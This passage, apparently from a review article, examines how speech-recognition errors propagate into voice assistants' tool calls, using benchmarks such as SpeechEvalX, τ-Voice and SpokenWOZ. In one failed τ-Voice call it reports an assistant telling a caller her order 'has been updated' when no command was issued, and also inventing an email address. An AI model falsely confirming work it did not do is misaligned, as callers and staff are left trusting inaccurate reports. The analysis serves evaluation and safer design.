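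A changed negation did about nine times as much harm as a changed function word. The intervals for negations and numbers overlap, so it is uncertain which of the two did more harm, but both clearly did more than function words. Losing an intent word did less harm than losing a number, probably because other words in a request also indicate what the caller wants, whereas in "move it to the thirtieth" only "thirtieth" indicates the date.

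The last column covers errors that the three recognisers made on their own. It shows a similar pattern, and also how often each kind of error occurred. Negation errors were the most dangerous but also the rarest. Errors in numbers and names came before a wrong call 72 times, compared with 20 for negations, so a hospital that guarded only against a lost "don't" would miss most of the wrong bookings. These counts are less conclusive than the results from the edits, because a transcript with several errors can appear in several rows.

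Wang and colleagues also tested whether a word's role helps predict which edits will cause a failure. They scored each prediction method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Simple facts about the edit, such as its size, scored 0.62. Two measures of how far the meaning had shifted raised this to 0.70, a yes-or-no label for whether the word mattered to the task raised it to 0.73, and the word's exact role raised it to 0.78. On a different language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the same predictor scored 0.74 with the exact role and 0.69 with the yes-or-no label. Developers can use the method to choose what to test, but an assistant can't use it during a call because it requires the true transcript.

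In all, the edits harmed 216 calls:

| What went wrong | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right command and blanks, wrong value | 103 | 47.7% |
| Missing or invalid blanks | 48 | 22.2% |
| Wrong command | 42 | 19.4% |
| Acted when it shouldn't have, or the reverse | 17 | 7.9% |
| Output that software couldn't read | 6 | 2.8% |

Software can reject the unreadable outputs and many of those with missing slots. It would have much more trouble catching the wrong values and wrong commands, which make up two thirds of the cases, because a command to book the thirteenth is as well formed as one to book the thirtieth.

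The study is a preprint, and its exact percentages won't carry over to a hospital. The speech was synthetic, all the requests were in English, and each needed at most one command, so the model had no chance to ask a question or notice a contradiction later in the call. Both language models were small models from 2024, and larger ones may do better. The edits also didn't reflect how likely a recogniser is to make each mistake.

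Laskar and colleagues found smaller losses with stronger models. On 313 requests that needed a command, putting a recogniser in front of the language model lowered scores by 1.7 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, 3.3 for Qwen3-Omni and 5.2 for GPT-Realtime-1.5. Their speech was also synthetic, and they scored text values by similarity of meaning, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. When they made the requests vaguer and gave them to the models as text, the vaguer wording alone lowered Qwen3-Omni's score by 24.6 points, far more than the 3.3 it lost with the recogniser.

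When the same models received the audio directly, wrong values were again the most common failures, at 39.5% to 57.2%. Wrong decisions about whether to use a tool made up 25.8% to 37.4% of failures, compared with 7.9% in SpeechEvalX. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the direct audio may not explain the difference.

### Repairs that hide the error

Language models learn to produce likely text, which makes them good at guessing what a garbled sentence was meant to be. Some developers use this ability to correct the transcript before any other step. Other assistants have no separate correction step, but the model still has to interpret odd wording when it fills in a command.

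The guesses are often good, but those that are fluent and wrong are dangerous. When *AVERT* (Lee and Pfister, 2026) added a text-only correction step to a system that tracks what callers want, the share of turns with a fully correct record rose from 33.0% to 38.3%.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, counted the words a corrector fixed separately from those it broke. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct transcripts with and without access to the original audio. These examples come from their recordings of medical dictation:

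| Spoken | Transcript before correction | Corrected from text alone | Corrected with the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss of hair | loss of hair | loss of hearing | loss of hair |
| oxiconazole | oxyconosol | oxycontin | oxiconazole |
| seizure | see you soon | see you soon | seizure |
| forxiga 10mg tablet | forxa 10 mg tablet | forxiga 10 mg tablet | forxa 10 mg tablet |

Oxiconazole is an antifungal drug and OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller. "Oxyconosol" isn't a word, so software that looked it up in a list of medicines would find nothing and could ask the caller to repeat it. "Oxycontin" would pass the same check, so the correction turned a detectable non-understanding into a misunderstanding. The last row shows the opposite case, in which the model correctly supplied the name of a diabetes drug from its own knowledge but did worse when given the audio.

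When Gemini corrected its own transcripts from text alone, it introduced at least one error into 12.8% of the correct transcripts of medical dictation, 16.3% of those of Russian audiobooks, and 31.9% of those of synthetic Russian speech. When it also had the audio, the rates were between 1.0% and 2.6%. The text-only corrector had instructions to leave a passage alone if it was unsure, so such instructions are not enough protection.

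On the medical recordings, text-only correction lowered the word error rate (WER) by 0.9 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. A developer looking only at WER would conclude that the corrector was harmless or slightly useful, and would miss the problem.

Some of the "broken" transcripts contained only a change of spelling, so the rate of harmful changes is lower than the rate of "broken" transcripts. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the audio may not explain all of the difference in results. A second model, Voxtral, rarely changed anything and didn't show the same pattern. Kudryavtsev and colleagues measured transcripts, not bookings, and nobody seems to have measured how often an assistant silently makes the same kind of repair while filling in a command. Such a repair would leave a plausible value in the slot and no corrected transcript to inspect.

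Correcting a transcript can be riskier when speech recognition is more accurate, because nearly all the words a corrector could change are already right. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that when fewer than 2% of words are wrong, strong language models rewrite correct words into forms they tend to produce, for example changing "home is" to "home's".

A language model can also build convincing text around a recogniser's error. In an example from *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a doctor says "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and the recogniser writes "hypotension" (low blood pressure). The model writes a coherent medical note about the wrong condition, which a busy reader is unlikely to question. The paper offers this as an argument and doesn't measure how often it happens.

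One remedy is to keep a record of which words may have been misheard. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a detector that marks parts of a transcript that may be wrong and labels the cause, such as noise or a missing word, so that the language model can ask about them. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) describes a system that runs an error detector before the corrector and a check after it. Lee and Pfister compare each proposed value with the audio. Their full system raised the share of fully correct turns from 38.3% to 40.1%, but it reached 39.7% without the audio check, so most of the gain came from comparing values across turns.

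### Measures that count the important words

A recogniser can improve its WER without getting more of the important words right. In *Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025), extra training text cut WER by a relative 35% but did not significantly improve results on names and other key values. The added text came from conversations about a different city, so it taught the model common phrasing but not the relevant names.

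*Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) defines the *entity error rate* as the share of names, dates and other key details that the recogniser failed to get completely right. If one part of a two-part surname is wrong, the whole name counts as an error. Developers can narrow the measure further. The Spanish negotiation study computes a separate error rate for sums of money, because errors in them cost money.

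Entity measures have a blind spot of their own. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey of ways to correct transcripts, warns that they can miss critical errors in verbs. They would also miss a lost "don't", which SpeechEvalX found to be the most damaging kind of error. Another option is to judge whether the whole sentence still means the same thing, as *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) proposes. Applied to the patient's fourteen-word request, the measures give very different results:

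| Measure | "don't" missing | "thirtieth" heard as "thirteenth" | "my" heard as "the", one "the" missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 7% | 7% | 14% |
| Entity error rate, counting the two dates | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Same meaning? | No | No | Yes |
| Correct tool call, if nothing catches the error? | No | No | Yes |

Judging meaning needs a person or another language model, which can make mistakes too. Comparing the tool call with the correct one is more objective, but a developer has to know the correct call for every test request.

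These measures don't show how well the assistant copes after an error. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* defines a measure for this, the share of tasks completed among calls in which the recogniser made a mistake. An assistant with a mediocre recogniser could score well on it by asking good questions. Getting the key details right still matters a great deal, since Bogavelli and colleagues found that it correlated strongly (0.93) with how well the whole call went across cascades.

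### Keeping every slot right

Every detail of a booking must be correct. Researchers who study dialogue state therefore often use *joint goal accuracy*, which *OLISIA* (2023) defines as the share of turns with a correct state. The state is correct only if every slot gathered so far is right, so if a caller's first detail is recorded wrongly and never corrected, every later turn also counts as wrong.

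Joint goal accuracy comes from a series of public competitions. The 31 entries in *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (DSTC2; Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) had to track callers who might change their minds during the conversation. The recogniser used in the live calls had a word error rate (WER) of 29%. In a later experiment on the same calls, *Encoding Word Confusion Networks with Recurrent Neural Networks for Dialog State Tracking* (2017) reported a joint goal accuracy of 63.8% with that recogniser's output and 78.3% with transcripts typed by people.

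Research then moved largely to written conversations, where systems appeared to do well. Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022) found in *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)* that some of this success came from memorizing training data. When they replaced Cambridge with New York in a MultiWOZ request, one system still entered Cambridge, a destination it had seen in training. Its joint goal accuracy fell from 55.4% to 20.8% when the test used new names and times.

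For the competition, they had people speak the callers' side of these revised conversations. Their largest model scored 52.8% on the written text, 32.1% on synthetic speech, 27.9% when people read the requests aloud and 26.1% when people put the requests in their own words. The best of the 11 entries reached 37.9%. These results suggest that SpeechEvalX and other tests with synthetic speech underestimate the errors that real callers would cause.

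Si and colleagues recorded 5,700 telephone conversations between people (249 hours). A model that scored 57.5% on written MultiWOZ scored 22.7% on these recordings, and the best system they tried scored 25.7%. Lee and Pfister report that by 2026 the best published system had reached 45.5%, under a scoring rule that allows small misspellings in names.

| Test | Joint goal accuracy with written or typed words | With recognised speech |
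|---|---|---|
| DSTC2 | 78.3% | 63.8% |
| DSTC11, in callers' own words | 52.8% | 26.1% |
| SpokenWOZ | 57.5%, on other conversations | 22.7% |

Recognition errors account for only part of these gaps. People on the telephone also hesitate, correct themselves and spread a number over several turns. In SpokenWOZ, the models scored higher when the researchers excluded details that callers gave in pieces. *How Robust r u?* (2021), which describes the tenth competition in the series, found that recognition errors lowered a measure of correct slot values by 5% to 6%. Differences in phrasing and in the city callers asked about had just as large an effect.

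A system with low joint goal accuracy can still complete many of its users' requests. In SpokenWOZ, the system that scored 25.7% on joint goal accuracy completed 52.1% of requests in a separate test of whole conversations. Recognition errors in earlier turns do lower joint goal accuracy, however. When Druart and colleagues replaced the transcripts of all earlier turns with the correct words and left only the current turn to the recogniser, it rose from 34.0% to 40.1%.

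### Six details in one call

Suppose the hospital's assistant needs six details to move an appointment: name, date of birth, telephone number, clinic, old date and new date. If it gets each one right 97% of the time, and an error in one makes an error in another no more likely, the chance of getting all six right is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

About one call in six would have at least one wrong detail, unless someone caught it.

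In practice, errors cluster. A caller on a noisy bus, or with an accent that the recogniser handles badly, is likely to have trouble with several details. Suppose 90% of callers have each detail right 99% of the time and the other 10% only 80% of the time. The average is (0.9 × 0.99) + (0.1 × 0.80) = 0.971, so it is still about 97%. For 1,000 callers, the results would be:

| Callers | Each detail right | All six right | Callers with a wrong detail |
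|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 99% | 94% | about 53 |
| 100 | 80% | 26% | about 74 |
| All 1,000 | 97% | 87% | about 127 |

The overall success rate is higher than the 83% in the simple calculation because many errors fall on the same calls. But well over half of the failed calls come from the smaller group, which makes up a tenth of the callers.

In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) tested voice assistants that take in audio directly, using simulated callers who gave details for a database. In calls with three details, the assistants got 75% of the individual details right and all three right in 53% of calls. If errors were independent, all three would have been right in about 42% of calls (0.75³). The higher observed figure is consistent with errors clustering in certain calls, though this part of the study was small and the difference could be partly chance.

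The kind of detail also made a large difference. In calls that asked for only one detail, Ray and Barres counted a success if the assistant got it right under all three test conditions: ordinary audio, heavy noise, and frequent interruptions. Across the systems, the success rate was 60% for dates, 47% for telephone numbers, 30% for people's names and 2% for medicines. An assistant that received the same tasks as text got every one right. A call that asks for both a date and a medicine is therefore much less likely to succeed than the average call that asks for one detail.

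An overall success rate can't show which callers have the failures. An assistant that got each detail right 97.8% of the time for every caller would get all six right in about 87% of calls, the same overall rate as the assistant that fails three quarters of the smaller group.

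## How an error lasts through a call and reaches the caller

A wrong value that nobody catches stays in the dialogue state, and the assistant uses it in later steps. Suppose the hospital's assistant mishears the patient's "thirtieth" as "thirteenth" and treats her request as one for a different time on the same day. It searches for free times on 13 November and offers her 10:15 or 2:40. She picks 10:15, thinking it is on the thirtieth. The assistant now has the wrong date and a time chosen from that date's free times. If she corrects the date later, the assistant has to search again, because 10:15 may not be free on the thirtieth.

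*μ-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that serve several people in one conversation, describes another test, DuplexLedger, which checks whether an assistant can write, update, ignore and retain details. A failed update is harder to spot than a failed write, which leaves a blank that software can detect. If the patient says "the thirtieth, no, sorry, the twenty-third" and the assistant misses the correction, the dialogue state contains the thirtieth, a date she did say.

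The wrong value may remain even after the assistant hears a correction. If the system uses the stored conversation as the dialogue state, both values stay in it, and the language model has to determine at every turn which one to use.

An error can also outlast the call. Many assistants leave a transcript or summary for staff, who may act on it hours later without having heard the caller. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents*, which introduces tools for checking recordings, warns that a transcript can look complete when recognition errors have changed words or left out details. A receptionist who reads "patient asked to cancel" has no reason to doubt it. Keeping the recording with the note lets her check, but she will do so only if something makes her suspicious.

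### When the identity check fails

A hospital assistant has to match the caller to a patient record before it can look up or change an appointment. An error in the caller's name or date of birth therefore affects every request in the call, however well the assistant hears the rest. Jain and Kumar's study of contact-centre calls, *Entity Exchange in the Wild*, lists failed verification and incorrect database updates among the consequences of getting such details wrong.

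If the misheard details match nobody, the assistant can detect the error and ask again, but if they match another patient, it will carry on with the wrong record. Software that accepts similar-sounding names will find more of the callers whose names the recogniser got slightly wrong, but it will also be more likely to open another patient's record.

Asking again corrects fewer errors than it would if the attempts were independent, because the caller still has the same surname, accent and telephone line. Suppose the identity check fails at the first attempt for 10% of callers. If the attempts were independent, only 1% would fail twice. If instead half of those who fail once fail again, 5% of callers get no further, and improvements to the rest of the system can't raise the success rate above 95%.

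### The same tasks by text and by voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors add up over whole calls by giving voice assistants 278 customer-service tasks already used to test text assistants: 114 for a shop, 114 for a telecoms company and 50 for an airline. Most of the team work at Sierra, which builds customer-service assistants.

In each task, a simulated caller asks for something such as a refund or a flight change, and the assistant must follow the company's rules and use its database. The assistant passes only if the database ends in the correct state, so making three of four required changes counts as a failure. Some tasks are also graded on what the assistant told the caller.

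GPT-4.1, a language model, wrote the caller's lines, and a speech synthesiser spoke them. In the clean condition, callers had American accents, there was no background noise, and nobody interrupted. The realistic condition added other accents, street or indoor noise, gaps in the audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people such as "hold on". Both conditions used telephone-quality sound.

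The table gives the share of tasks completed at the first attempt. Each voice column shows the clean result and then the realistic one.

| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Google, voice | OpenAI, voice | xAI, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 54% | 31%, 26% | 49%, 35% | 51%, 38% |
| Shop | 81% | 76% | 45%, 30% | 71%, 45% | 48%, 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 28%, 30% | 48%, 40% | 46%, 36% |
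| Telecoms | 90% | 34% | 20%, 18% | 28%, 21% | 58%, 40% |

The best voice system, xAI's, completed 51% of tasks on clean audio, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text. Speech probably accounts for only part of that gap. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and a caller would hear that delay as silence, though a text user may tolerate it. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, completed 54% of the tasks in text, only slightly more than xAI's system did by voice. No model was tested in both text and voice, so the results can't separate the effect of speech from the effect of weaker reasoning.

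Ray and colleagues also added accents, noise and turn-taking difficulties one at a time, using only the shop tasks:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise and poor audio | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Interruptions, coughs and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

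Before rounding, accents lowered scores by 10 points on average, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between systems. Accents lowered the score of xAI's system by 18 points and that of Google's by only 1, while Google's system lost most from turn-taking. xAI's system seemed to gain 4 points from interruptions and coughs, but this is probably chance, since each figure is based on 114 tasks. Ray and colleagues ran the clean and realistic tests twice, and the drop from clean to realistic was statistically significant for all three systems.

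The accents came from a synthesiser, so Ray and colleagues call those results indicative. A real caller from Sichuan may be easier or harder to understand than a synthetic voice imitating one. The simulated callers were also more patient than real people and never forgot anything they had been told.

Turn-taking errors help to explain how an assistant loses its place in a call. Under realistic conditions, Google's system failed to reply to 19% of the caller's turns. OpenAI's replied to almost everything, and correctly ignored only 5% of coughs and similar noises and 10% of remarks meant for someone else. If a patient tells her child to wait while an assistant like this is reading out the new date, it may stop and answer her as if she had spoken to it.

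### What went wrong in 91 failed calls

Two reviewers identified the first serious error in each of 91 failed calls, which were not chosen at random. Of these, 43 used clean audio and involved tasks that two text models had completed but most of the voice systems had not. The other 48 used realistic audio and involved tasks that most of the voice systems had completed with clean audio but not under realistic conditions.

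| First serious error | Clean | Realistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant reasoned or acted wrongly | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Assistant misheard | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Assistant invented something | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Assistant failed to detect speech or went silent | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Assistant ran out of time | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Reasoning errors were slightly more common than mishearing when the audio was clean, and equally common under realistic conditions. They included changing the wrong item, losing track of the conversation and failing to ask for a spelling when told to. In 51 of the 77 calls where the assistant was at fault, the first serious error was not mishearing, so better speech recognition alone would not have prevented it.

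Mishearing still matters, because the reviewers traced a third of the assistants' failures to a transcription error. One misheard surname is enough to make a call fail if the assistant can't get past the identity check without it. The abstract of a talk on the same test, QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), seems to understate the problem when it describes failure as rarely due to a single bad transcription and more often due to small distortions that build up.

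Identity checks were the main bottleneck in both groups of calls. Under the shop's rules, the assistants had to find the customer's account, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. They also had instructions to ask for letter-by-letter spelling, and to ask again if the check failed. They still got names and email addresses wrong after callers spelled them out. Under realistic conditions, some assistants went silent after several failed attempts.

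The counts indicate which kinds of error occurred, but they don't measure how common each kind is across all failed calls. The reviewers initially agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion. All three systems were speech-to-speech models, so it can be hard to tell whether a model misrecognized a name or recognized it correctly and then used it wrongly.

### How newer systems score

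The three systems date from December 2025 to February 2026, and their scores are already outdated. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later account of the test, reports that the best voice score rose from 30% for an August 2025 model to 67% for an April 2026 xAI model. Sierra credits the last 29 points of that rise to xAI letting the model reason before it speaks.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has rerun the test on many newer systems. The table shows some results from its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in November 2026. The last column comes from a different test, in which real people called the assistants with simpler requests, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas.

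| System | τ-Voice tasks completed | Success in calls with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio (December 2025) | 22.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 93.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra), one trial | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% | 92.3% |

The best system now comes close to the 85% of tasks that GPT-5 completed in text, though it still fails one in five. Results from the two versions of Gemini 3.8 Live suggest that reasoning was a large part of the problem. The version with extended thinking completed more than twice as many τ-Voice tasks as the other, but did slightly worse in the simpler calls with real people.

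For a hospital that only moves appointments, the last column may be the better guide, since booking a dental check-up is much closer to its own work. Even on that task, the best system issued the wrong final command, or none, in about one call in twenty. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains that this figure leaves out calls in which the participant strayed from the task.

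Scores also depend on who runs the test. Sierra gives the xAI model 67%, but the leaderboard lists it as Grok Voice 1.0 with 52.1%. That 15-point difference between two runs of nominally the same test is larger than the gap between many competing products. The leaderboard has no review of failed calls, so it doesn't show whether identity checks are still the main bottleneck.

### Claiming that a change has been made

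One failed call in τ-Voice, answered by Google's system, shows how an assistant can get most of its job wrong while sounding helpful throughout. The simulated caller, Mei Patel, has a 1,000-piece jigsaw that is too hard for her child, and she wants to exchange it for the easiest one in the shop. She also thinks she mistyped her address and wants it corrected on her profile and her orders.

Before the caller has given any personal details, the assistant makes up an email address, looks it up and finds no account. She then spells her name and gives her postcode, and the assistant finds her account. It offers her a 500-piece jigsaw puzzle, and she says "Yes, please." The assistant is silent for about five seconds, so she moves on to her address, and the assistant never returns to the puzzle.

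The assistant reads out the caller's address, and she corrects the house number from 443 to 445. It recognizes the number correctly and updates her profile. When she asks it to use the new address for all her orders, it offers to change one of them. She agrees, and it tells her that the order's shipping address "has been updated", although it has issued no command to update it. She thanks it and ends the call after three minutes, with one of the four required changes made.

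The assistant had correctly recognized both the address and her agreement, so a recognition error did not cause the false claim. A likely explanation is that a language model learns which sentences usually follow others. After a customer says "Yes, update it", the model is very likely to produce a confirmation, whether or not it has issued the command.

The hospital patient would miss her appointment on 13 November and arrive at the clinic on the 30th, believing it was booked for that day. The clinic's record would show that she missed the appointment, but not why. She would have had no reason to ring back, because the assistant had told her that everything was settled.

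### From the reply text to the sound

Even when the reply text is correct, the caller may hear something else. Before a synthesiser can speak, software has to expand numbers, symbols and abbreviations into words, a step called *text normalisation*. The same written form can often stand for different words:

| Written reply | What the caller should hear | What she might hear |
|---|---|---|
| 03/04 | the third of April | March the fourth |
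| 2.5 mg | two point five milligrams | twenty-five milligrams |
| 14 Park Dr | fourteen Park Drive | fourteen Park Doctor |
| B0O7 | B, zero, letter O, seven | B, oh, oh, seven |

"Park Doctor" sounds wrong, and most callers would work out what it meant, but the first two errors sound normal. A lost decimal point makes a dose ten times as large, and a British patient who hears "March the fourth" cannot know that it came from an American date format. Designers can avoid some of these errors by having the software write out "the third of April" before the text reaches the synthesiser.

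The synthesiser can also skip, repeat or change a character. This is a particular risk with strings of letters and digits, because they have no meaning that would make a slip obvious. In a cascade, the stored reply text would still be correct, so a developer reading it after a complaint would find nothing wrong.

τ-Voice would miss these errors too. Its simulated caller reads the text of the assistant's reply and never hears the audio. Ray and colleagues defend this on the grounds that reviewers could understand the assistant's speech in all 91 calls they examined. But a clearly spoken wrong digit is just as easy to understand as the right one. Finding it requires comparing the audio with the correct value, which is what EVA-Bench does with its measure of spoken accuracy.

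How well a caller can catch an error depends on what she already knows. If the assistant tells the patient that her appointment is on "Monday the thirteenth of November", she may notice the error because she asked for the thirtieth, or because the thirteenth is a Friday in 2026. She cannot check a reference number this way, because she has never seen the right one and "F7403" sounds as plausible as "S7403". Over the telephone she may also mishear "ess" as "eff" and write down the wrong letter even if the synthesiser said the right one.

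Nobody discovers the mistake until she calls back and quotes the number. The number then matches no booking, or matches someone else's, and the identity check fails because of an error from the first call. Texting her the number avoids the problem, provided the assistant has the right mobile number.

### Replying from the conversation or from the saved record

In the simplest design, the language model writes the spoken confirmation from the conversation, which contains its interpretation of the caller's request. In a safer design, software retrieves the booking from the database after the command has run and builds the confirmation from that record.

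Suppose the patient has asked to move her appointment from 13 to 30 November. The table shows how the two designs would handle different errors.

| What went wrong | Reply written from the conversation | Reply written from the saved record |
|---|---|---|
| The model issued no command | "It's now on the thirtieth" (false) | "It's on the thirteenth" (true) |
| The database rejected the command | "It's now on the thirtieth" (false, if the model ignores the rejection) | "It's on the thirteenth" (true) |
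| The model heard "thirtieth" but saved the twentieth | "It's now on the thirtieth" (false) | "It's on the twentieth" (true) |
| The recogniser heard "twentieth", and the model saved that | "It's now on the twentieth" (true) | "It's on the twentieth" (true) |
| The synthesiser said the wrong date | Wrong date | Wrong date |

In the first three rows, a reply based on the conversation gives the patient the date she wants to hear, so she hangs up satisfied. If the reply uses the saved record instead, she hears the date the clinic will use and has a chance to object. This argument for the second design isn't backed by a measured comparison, but it is strong because a reply that takes its facts from the database can't falsely claim that the task was completed.

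Neither design catches everything. In the fourth row, both replies are true but the booking is still wrong, so the patient has to notice the wrong date, as with any read-back. In the last row, the error enters after the software has looked up the record. The software must also look up the right records. In the jigsaw call, a reply confirming only the new profile address would have been true, but it would not have told Mei Patel that the exchange had failed. To tell her, the assistant would have had to keep a list of her requests and check each one against the saved records before ending the call.

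The Indian Express' *What Is Launa-Omni?* reports that Salesforce presents the readable reply text of its hybrid model, Launa-Omni, as a way for teams to examine an answer and correct it before the caller hears it. Nobody can do this by hand during a live call, so software would have to do it in a fraction of a second. A simple rule could cover the most dangerous case by blocking phrases such as "has been updated" unless a command has succeeded since the caller's request.

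### What people do with a wrong answer

Whether a wrong answer causes harm depends on what the listener does next. The best-known study of this question, *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018), is now mainly of historical interest because it predates assistants built on large language models. The researchers gave 54 people medical problems to put to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant, assigning both the problems and the assistants at random.

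Participants asked in their own words, as many times as they liked, until they decided what to do or gave up. Clinicians then rated how much harm each chosen action could have caused a patient.

The participants reached a decision in 168 of 394 attempts (43%). In 49 of those (29%), the action could have caused some harm, and in 27 (16%) it could have caused death. These are 12% and 7% of all attempts, but the lower figures may understate the risk, since a person who gives up on an assistant may also fail to get help elsewhere.

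Nobody in the experiment acted on the advice, so the harms were only potential. The researchers chose the medical problems, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary questions lead to dangerous decisions. The study does show that people sometimes settle on a dangerous action after talking to an assistant, without realising that anything has gone wrong.

Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) later tested ways to prevent this in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, using problems that had already led to potentially harmful recommendations. They randomly varied whether the assistant paraphrased the question correctly or incorrectly, and whether it warned people to speak to a doctor before acting. A paraphrase could show people that the assistant had answered a different question from the one they asked.

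That experiment came from the same research group as the 2018 study, so it isn't an independent replication. It also used only problems already known to go wrong, so it can't show how often problems go wrong in general. *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts* examined whether assistants' answers to health questions were appropriate, not what people did after hearing them. The 29% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a current assistant. A present-day language model would probably give better medical answers than Siri did in 2018, and it would also complete far more of the conversations, so more people would get an answer to act on.

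## Whether speech-to-speech models avoid the problem

A speech-to-speech model doesn't depend on a separate transcript, so a recogniser's wrong word can't enter its input. But it still has to work out from the sound whether the patient said "thirteenth" or "thirtieth", and it can get that wrong.

### The arguments for and against a transcript

The recogniser in a typical cascade passes on one wording and discards the others, even if the correct date came a close second. A model that keeps the audio can, in principle, weigh both dates against the rest of the call. Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues (2026) add in *Audio2Tool* that text leaves out intonation, which can show what a speaker means. A patient who says "yes" after a long hesitation may not have agreed, but the transcript contains only the word "yes".

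Direct models can also be faster. *DuplexSLA* (2026) describes a speech model that issued tool calls about as accurately as a cascade in 900 test cases, with roughly a quarter of the delay.

OpenAI sells both kinds of system, and its guide to voice agents recommends separate stages for developers who want to inspect or change the text between them, or replace one component without changing the others. A hospital, for example, could check each transcript against its own rules before the assistant replied, and switch to a recogniser that was better at medicine names. AssemblyAI, which sells speech recognition and so has a commercial interest, argues that buyers of a single speech model give up this control.

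A cascade can also use any text model, including the strongest. *VoxMind* (2026) favours end-to-end systems but acknowledges that spoken models generally lag behind text models in understanding fine detail and in writing tool calls with the right parameters. The choice of text model also affects those parameters. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the kind of input they would receive in a cascade. Six chose the right tool at rates within 6.4 points of one another, but their overall scores differed by up to 24.4 points, largely because of wrong values, actions in the wrong order and broken rules. However, accurate cascades can be slow. The three most accurate ones that Bogavelli and colleagues tested took more than 5 seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool.

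Some products combine the two approaches. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, a speech model talks to the caller and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate system, which can be a company's existing text-based software.

### A speech model that behaves like a cascade

Most comparisons of the two designs also compare two different language models, so a difference in score may come entirely from the language models and not from how each design handles sound. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Jayadev Billa avoided this by comparing each of three speech models with a system that paired Whisper large-v3 with the speech model's own language model. He also tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose language model isn't available separately.

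Billa defines the extra information in the sound as

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where A is the audio, T the transcript, Y the correct answer, and I a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the difference is close to zero, the transcript contains everything the task needs. A speech model and a cascade with the same language model should then give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. For appointment dates, the difference is close to zero only if the recogniser rarely gets a date wrong.

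The speech model Ultravox came close to this prediction. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ultravox and its matching cascade scored 0.93 when sorting news stories into four topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 when judging whether a comment was positive. If the four topics are equally common, a kappa of 0.93 means the two systems gave the same answer about 95% of the time. When both got a topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In most of those cases the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model. The speech model Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.85, but it was no more accurate.

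Billa also looked for a transcript inside the speech models by converting their internal states into words. About a third of the words from Ultravox's last layer appeared in the true transcript. One sentence containing "House of Commons on April 27th 1992" came out as "the House of Commons in July". This method is crude, so the model may have kept the date in some other form. When Billa gave the rough text to a second copy of Ultravox's language model, the copy agreed with Ultravox on news topics (0.94), but hardly at all on whether a comment was positive (0.14), which can depend on a single "not".

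Erasing the text-related part of the internal states reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task, while erasing a random part of the same size lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 points. Billa concludes that the models depend on an internal transcript. But guessing among four topics would be right a quarter of the time, so accuracy near zero suggests that the erasure stopped the models from giving usable answers. The result is therefore weaker evidence that they normally work from a transcript.

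To test the effect of noise, Billa added other people's voices to the recordings. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels (dB), where the speech and the added voices have equal power, the stronger Whisper cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points. The speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on the comments and common-sense questions. On comments, Gemini was 2.0 points ahead of the cascade in clean audio but 5.6 points behind it at 0 dB.

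### Two studies in which direct audio did better

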